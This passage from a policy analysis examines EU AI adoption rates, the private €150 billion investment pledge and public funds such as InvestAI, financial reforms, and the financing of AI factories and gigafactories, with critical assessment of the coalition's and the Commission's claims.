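The coalition presented more partnerships at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. SpaceDaily reported that there were 18, worth €1 billion in investment by the initiative's own count, or about €56 million each on average. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, private investment pledges at the whole summit totalled €12 billion.

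Many companies used the summit to expand existing partnerships, according to *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025). SAP and Mistral, for example, announced a deal in Berlin, but General Catalyst had already cited their cooperation as an example in February. Public information about the 18 partnerships still consists mostly of the announcements. These do not separate new spending from money the companies would have spent anyway, and a partnership counts as adoption only once employees or customers use the product.

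### Who uses AI, and what stops the others

Across the EU, 20% of companies used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The share was highest in Denmark, at 42%, followed by Finland and Sweden. It was 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania.

National figures for 2026 show continued growth. In Germany, 37% of companies with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% in 2025, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026. Larger companies are much more likely to use AI. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts the share at 83% among companies with at least 100 employees. Colajanni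 found that small and medium-sized companies lagged behind in every country she examined.

These statistics count a company that summarises documents with a chatbot the same as one that runs a factory with AI. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of companies, followed by creating images, video or audio, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Much of the recent growth may therefore be in office work rather than in the industrial uses that the coalition hopes Europe will lead.

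A comparison with the United States also suggests that Europe's problem is how narrowly companies use AI. The EIB surveyed more than 12,000 EU companies and 800 American ones between April and July 2025. Finance Connect reported that 37% of the EU companies and 36% of the American ones used generative AI. But 81% of the American companies that used AI used it in more than two activities, compared with 55% in Europe, according to European Business Magazine. This supports the coalition's complaint that too many projects remain pilots.

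Among companies with 50 to 249 employees, the most common reason for not using AI in 2025 was a lack of expertise, at 10.5%, compared with 6.4% for incompatible equipment or software and 5.7% for cost, according to Eurostat data analysed by EUTechLoop and published by Euronews. Danish and Finnish companies were among the most likely to report a lack of expertise, although their countries lead in adoption. This may be because companies notice which skills they lack only when they try to use AI seriously.

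A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 also identified costs and skills as the obstacles to wider use of AI among small and mid-sized companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Some 42% of the companies surveyed already used AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers organise work), but most users described their use as limited and experimental.

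EIB (2025) lists uncertainty, a shortage of skilled workers and energy costs as the main obstacles to investment. The survey asked about investment in general, and the uncertainty that 83% of companies cited was not specifically legal. But the bank, like the coalition, sees simpler rules and a more integrated market as ways to improve companies' prospects.

Legal uncertainty therefore seems to be a secondary obstacle to the everyday use of AI. Danish and Romanian companies are subject to the same AI Act and GDPR, yet Danish ones are eight times as likely to use AI. Adoption in Finland also jumped before the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. But the AI Act imposes few duties on most everyday uses, such as summarising text. Unclear rules are a much bigger problem for companies that build AI into medical devices or hiring tools, and there are too few of these companies to show up in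 a general survey. The coalition's legal complaints may be valid for them but explain little of Europe's overall adoption gap.

### The Apply AI Strategy

The Commission published its own plan for adoption, the Apply AI Strategy, on 8 October 2025. It covers the public sector and ten industries, including health care, manufacturing, energy and defence. The Commission wants organisations to consider using AI whenever they make strategic decisions. It set aside about €1 billion for the strategy from existing EU programmes.

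Much of this matches what General Catalyst requested, including sector projects, training and closer cooperation between developers and users. But the Commission pays more attention to small companies. It is turning the EU's network of digital innovation hubs, which advise local businesses, into centres where companies can get help with AI. Small companies lag far behind in adopting AI, so this addresses a gap in the coalition's model, which relies on large companies and fast-growing start-ups. A separate Data Union Strategy on access to data followed in November 2025.

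It is too early to credit the strategy with the growth in 2026. Statistics Finland measured adoption only about half a year after the strategy appeared, and the EU-wide share had already risen by half between 2024 and 2025.

The Commission's strategy encourages public bodies to "buy European", with an emphasis on open-source AI, but it does not reserve a budget for young companies, which the anchor-customer model requires. It also does not oblige anyone to favour European suppliers. Such an obligation would require a change to EU procurement law, and the Commission included a revision of that law in its 2026 work programme. SpaceDaily reported that one argument made at the Berlin summit for a European preference was that China and the United States already favour their own companies.

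A binding preference would give European start-ups more of the early sales that General Catalyst considers decisive. It could also slow adoption if hospitals and ministries had to reject a foreign system that was cheaper or worked better. The coalition wants both rapid adoption and a stronger European AI industry, but in public purchasing it may sometimes have to choose between them.

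## Raising capital and building computing capacity

A start-up that wins its first large customers still needs money to expand and computers to run its product. When the coalition launched in Paris, it announced €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years from more than 20 international investors. The launch text, reproduced in Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, names ten of them, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT, CVC and General Catalyst itself. Several are private equity firms, which mostly buy established companies rather than back young ones.

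### What the investors promised

A heading in the launch text describes the money as "earmarked" by the investors, but the sentence below it commits them only to "stand ready" to spend it when Europe has created a "transparent and targeted, competition-driven AI framework" with investments worth making. The same text includes a call for "drastically simplified" AI rules, but it does not define what would meet the investors' condition or who would decide.

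The €150 billion also combines new capital with "previously raised funds", but the text gives no breakdown. Investment firms usually raise money from pension funds and insurers, then invest it over several years, so part of the sum was already waiting to be invested somewhere, though not necessarily in Europe or in AI. The broad definition of an AI investment covers AI developers, businesses that use AI, and the energy and data centres behind it, so buying an ordinary manufacturer with a few AI projects might count.

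On 11 February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI, the Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion, and said the EU would "top up" the €150 billion that investors had pledged with €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the first public money would come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. The €200 billion included a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI models.

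In 2018, the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private investment combined. If InvestAI's €200 billion is spread over the same five years as the private pledge, it comes to €40 billion a year, twice the 2018 target. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the digital policy organisation Open Future, calls the €200 billion a tenfold increase on the 2018 ambition, but that is true only if the whole sum is compared with a single year's target.

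### How much of the money is new

Kerkmann and Bomke reported that by 18 November 2025 the initiative said about €20 billion had been mobilised for European AI companies and projects. An even pace would have produced €22.5 billion in the nine months since the launch, so the pledge seemed nearly on schedule.

Nobody outside the coalition can check this. Warso and Keseru found in June 2026 that neither the Commission nor the participating companies had published details of how the money would be distributed. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* reports that EU officials, asked for details in 2025, referred the question to the EU AI Champions Initiative, whose spokeswoman said only that the investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion".

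The initiative's €20 billion is more than European AI companies raised in venture capital in 2025. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, puts that funding at about $17.5 billion, or roughly €15.5 billion, up from just over $10 billion in 2024. Even if the initiative counted every one of those deals, at least a fifth of its total must have come from elsewhere, such as data centres, company takeovers or industrial groups' own spending. The total may include the €1.3 billion that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML reportedly invested in Mistral in September 2025. ASML supports the initiative, but the launch text does not name it among the investors.

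Whether €150 billion is a lot depends on what counts as AI investment. The pledge amounts to €30 billion a year, about twice the European AI venture market of 2025. But the OECD estimated total AI investment in the EU at €257 billion in 2023, using a much broader definition that includes companies' spending on putting AI to use. The pledge's annual amount is about an eighth of that, and the investors could fulfil the pledge without increasing total AI investment.

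Warso asks whether the capital would have come without the pledge, and suggests that a maturing market, high American valuations and European talent may explain much of the growth. This is plausible, but the rise in venture funding does not show whether she is right, because the pledge could have encouraged some of the deals. A list of investments, with the date on which each fund raised its money, would help answer the question. Commercial databases are a poor substitute because their results differ widely. When Warso and Keseru searched two of them for European AI companies founded since 2020, they got 8,036 results from one and 13,361 from the other.

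The public €50 billion is also hard to trace. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, recommended labelling AI spending consistently across all EU programmes. The Commission refused, citing cost and administrative burden.

### Investors' conditions

Warso considers the conditions attached to the pledge more important than the sum. She draws on the researcher Leevi Saari, who argues that there has been an "inversion of conditionality". Governments normally attach conditions to public money, such as keeping jobs in the country, but here private financiers set the terms on which they will help a government reach its goals. The EU then gains some independence from foreign technology but loses some freedom to decide domestic policy.

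The launch text supports this reading because it makes the money conditional on a change in the law. Warso and Keseru go further and wrongly call the July 2025 letter the investors' "pledge letter". The letter does not mention the €150 billion, and most of its signatories run companies that would receive or use investment rather than provide it.

The timing also suggests that the condition was not very strict. The initiative reported its €20 billion one day before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, and eight months before the law took effect. Investors were already spending while the rules they objected to were still in place. They may have expected a reform, but their spending weakens both the claim that regulation was holding the money back and Saari's argument, because a threat to withhold money has little effect if investors spend it anyway.

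Investors have reasons to care about the rules. They manage other people's savings, so they must consider returns when deciding whether to invest in a region. Venture funds lose money on many of their companies and depend on a few that grow very large, so a start-up that can sell across the EU under one set of rules is worth more to them than one that must adapt to each country. The EU AI Champions Initiative also argued in its letter that a postponement would send investors "a strong signal" that the EU was serious about simplification. However, a postponement is a questionable way to make rules predictable, and the argument for a larger market applies to company law, taxes and stock exchanges at least as much as to the AI Act.

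### Moving savings to growing companies

General Catalyst wants the EU to link AI investment to three financial reforms: the Capital Markets Union, insurers' capital rules and securitisation. It does not propose detailed changes to them.

The Capital Markets Union would make it easier for a saver in one country to finance a company in another. National differences in supervision, insolvency law and taxes make such investments costly to assess, which keeps much of Europe's savings in bank deposits or domestic assets. Banks are poorly suited to financing AI start-ups, which have few assets to offer as security and may make losses for years. These companies need investors who buy shares and accept that some start-ups will fail. The Commission renamed the project the Savings and Investments Union in March 2025. That December it proposed moving supervision of the most important trading venues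 from national authorities to the EU's markets regulator.

Insurers hold large sums for decades and could invest in growing companies for the long term. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, they must keep capital in reserve in case their investments lose value. For directly held unlisted shares, the standard reserve is about 49% of their value before adjustments, but it falls to 22% if the shares qualify as a long-term investment. A revision that applies from January 2027 makes it easier to qualify. This removes an obstacle to buying shares in AI companies but does not oblige insurers to do so, and those that do will bear more risk with a smaller reserve.

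Securitisation turns loans into investments that a bank can sell. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to manufacturers that are buying robots and software. It bundles the loans and divides the right to the repayments into three parts. An insurer buys the safest part for €85 million and is repaid first. A credit fund pays €10 million for a riskier part with a higher return, and the bank keeps the last €5 million, which absorbs the first losses. If borrowers fail to repay €7 million, the bank loses €5 million, the fund loses €2 million and the insurer loses nothing. The bank can lend the €95 million it received from the insurer and the fund to other borrowers.

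The Commission proposed lighter rules for securitisation in June 2025. The EU had tightened them after the 2008 financial crisis, when investors discovered that bundles of American mortgages were much riskier than their ratings implied. For AI, the reform would mostly help established companies that borrow to buy the technology, because few young AI developers have bank loans that banks could bundle.

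A common company form could matter more to those developers. The Commission has proposed one, often called the "28th regime" because a founder could choose it instead of any of the 27 national forms. An investor in Stockholm could buy shares in a Portuguese start-up that used this form without studying Portuguese company law. The IEP-Bocconi reflection group, based at Bocconi University in Milan, lists European market supervision and a "comprehensive" 28th regime, covering both company and securities law, as part of Europe's "unfinished agenda". General Catalyst's recommendations do not mention a common company form, although it fits their argument for a single market.

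Better capital markets would not necessarily spread AI investment evenly across the EU. According to the European Commission, ten metropolitan areas receive more than two-thirds of the EU's AI venture capital, led by Paris with €8 billion between 2020 and 2025. Places outside the capitals and major regional centres receive less than 1%.

### Public growth funds

While these reforms move slowly, public institutions have started investing alongside private funds, mainly in later funding rounds, where European companies often have to look for American money. The European Tech Champions Initiative, launched in 2023, is a fund that invests in other funds, which then choose the companies. The EIB Group and six member states committed €3.85 billion to it.

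A second phase began on 10 July 2026, with banks such as Santander and BBVA among the investors. EIF's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026) describes it as four times the size of the first. Warso and Keseru explain that the EIB Group had committed €1.25 billion of its own money and aimed to raise €15 billion in total. The rest of the €80 billion is an estimate of what other investors will add when the funds buy into companies.

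The Commission is also joining pension funds and other investors in the Scaleup Europe Fund, which will put billions of euros into late-stage companies. Pension savers would share in any losses, but Tamara Savic of the state-owned investment fund EIFO said in Fortune's *Can Europe's financial markets fuel an industrial revival?* (2025) that they would also share in the wealth these companies create.

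In late November 2026 the EU was planning to invest a further €50 billion in AI and quantum computing, according to CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, says the investment would be made through a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that depends on private money. He argues that the EU tends to meet its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it needs private investors to follow. InvestAI's gigafactory fund fits that pattern so far.

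| Plan | Headline amount | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Private pledge, February 2025 | €150 billion | About €20 billion by November 2025, by the initiative's own count |
| Public part of InvestAI | €50 billion | Largely existing programmes; national contributions unclear |
| InvestAI's gigafactory fund | €20 billion | No private capital raised by April 2026 |
| Tech Champions, first phase | €3.85 billion | Committed by the EIB Group and six member states |
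| Tech Champions, second phase | €80 billion | €15 billion target, of which €1.25 billion from the EIB Group |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | A plan that relies on private investors |

These amounts may overlap, so they cannot be added together. For example, a venture fund could invest money from the Tech Champions programme in an AI company alongside General Catalyst, and that money could be counted in more than one total.

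### Chips, power and American clouds

Companies told General Catalyst that they lacked access to graphics processors. The firm also said that local opposition and complicated permits for connecting data centres to the electricity grid kept even large companies from building the computing capacity they needed. It said telecoms companies had good networks but no working European cloud service to offer, so they continued to rely on American providers.

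General Catalyst recommends common data centre designs, which would let a supplier sell the same cooling unit or power system to many sites instead of redesigning it for each one. The firm expects this to lower costs and speed up construction. It also asks for simpler funding procedures, faster permits and public-private partnerships.

Common designs would do little to help a data centre that waits years for a power line. The Commission addressed that problem in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan promised a Cloud and AI Development Act, the kind of law Draghi had called for, with quicker permits for projects that use energy and water efficiently. The Commission included that law in its Tech Sovereignty Package for 2026, alongside a revision of the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor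 production in Europe. Of these measures, faster permits come closest to what General Catalyst asked for, but they would not add grid capacity by themselves.

Some companies are not waiting for the EU to build computing capacity. Kerkmann and Bomke mention an €11 billion data centre planned by the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. That is more than half of the gigafactory fund.

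Reliance on American clouds is harder to end. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud planned to offer German public bodies a service that runs Microsoft's software in Delos's own data centres, out of reach of the American authorities. Such a service protects data from foreign access, but the customer still depends on an American company for updates and new features.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's largest contribution to computing capacity goes through EuroHPC, a partnership that buys and runs public supercomputers. Since 2024 it has also been responsible for AI factories, which give start-ups, researchers and industry access to supercomputers suited to AI. EuroHPC selected 19 sites in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025, and added 13 "antennas" that provide access in other regions. The budget for supercomputers and AI factories together is up to €10 billion for 2021–2027,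 including national and private contributions.

Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, around four times as many as an AI factory. Von der Leyen compared the project to CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, because it would let scientists and companies of any size train the largest models. The Commission first planned four gigafactories and later up to five. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a call for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

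Regulation 2026/150, adopted in January 2026, gave the plan a legal basis and capped the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of building each gigafactory. Member states and private companies must find the rest. A €20 billion fund split equally among five sites would allow €4 billion for each, of which the EU would contribute at most €680 million. For seven such sites, the EU's maximum contribution would be €4.76 billion, more than the €4.12 billion the regulation allows for all of EuroHPC's work, including its ordinary supercomputers. The EU would therefore have to pay less than the maximum, choose cheaper sites or find more money.

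The EIB Group agreed in December 2025 to help with the financing but did not commit a specific sum. As of April 2026, the gigafactory fund still had no final structure. The call for bids three months later was a real step forward, but the data centres still have to be built.

### Demand, location and imported chips

Nobody knows whether enough customers will want what the gigafactories offer. Saari (2026), in *Political Economy of the Private AI*, objects that most public computing projects are designed for training models, while most future demand will come from using them. A company trains a model in one large run but may then need computing power every time a customer uses it. Saari also expects most of the profit to come from this use. If developers train their models on public machines and then run them on private clouds, the EU will have paid for part of the work, and American cloud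 companies may earn most of the income.

The Commission responds that large-scale computing should be open to every company, not only the biggest. It could also cite the 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories that it received in 2025, covering 60 possible sites in 16 member states. These show that companies want to build subsidised data centres, but they are not evidence that customers will use the capacity. One likely user is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

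The financing rules also affect where gigafactories will be built. Because the EU pays so little, a site needs a government and private partners that can cover at least 83% of the cost. This gives wealthy countries an advantage, even if electricity is cheaper or the grid less crowded elsewhere. The antennas partly address this by letting companies use a distant computer over the network, but they do not bring the construction work, tax revenue or technical jobs that governments hope for. Warso adds that the Commission has never made clear how it decided on gigafactories as the solution or €20 billion as the right amount.

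Dependence on imported chips is the hardest objection to answer. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from the American company Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan. At €30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost €3 billion, three-quarters of the budget of a €4 billion gigafactory. Most of the money would leave Europe, and the US government could restrict further deliveries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to much of the world, including Poland and several other EU countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

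The Commission's response is to support European chip production, and General Catalyst also sees Europe's chip-making equipment as a foundation to build on. Every producer of advanced chips needs ASML's machines, which gives Europe some bargaining power. But designing a competitive AI chip and building a factory for it would take many years, and the first gigafactories will have to buy their chips long before then.
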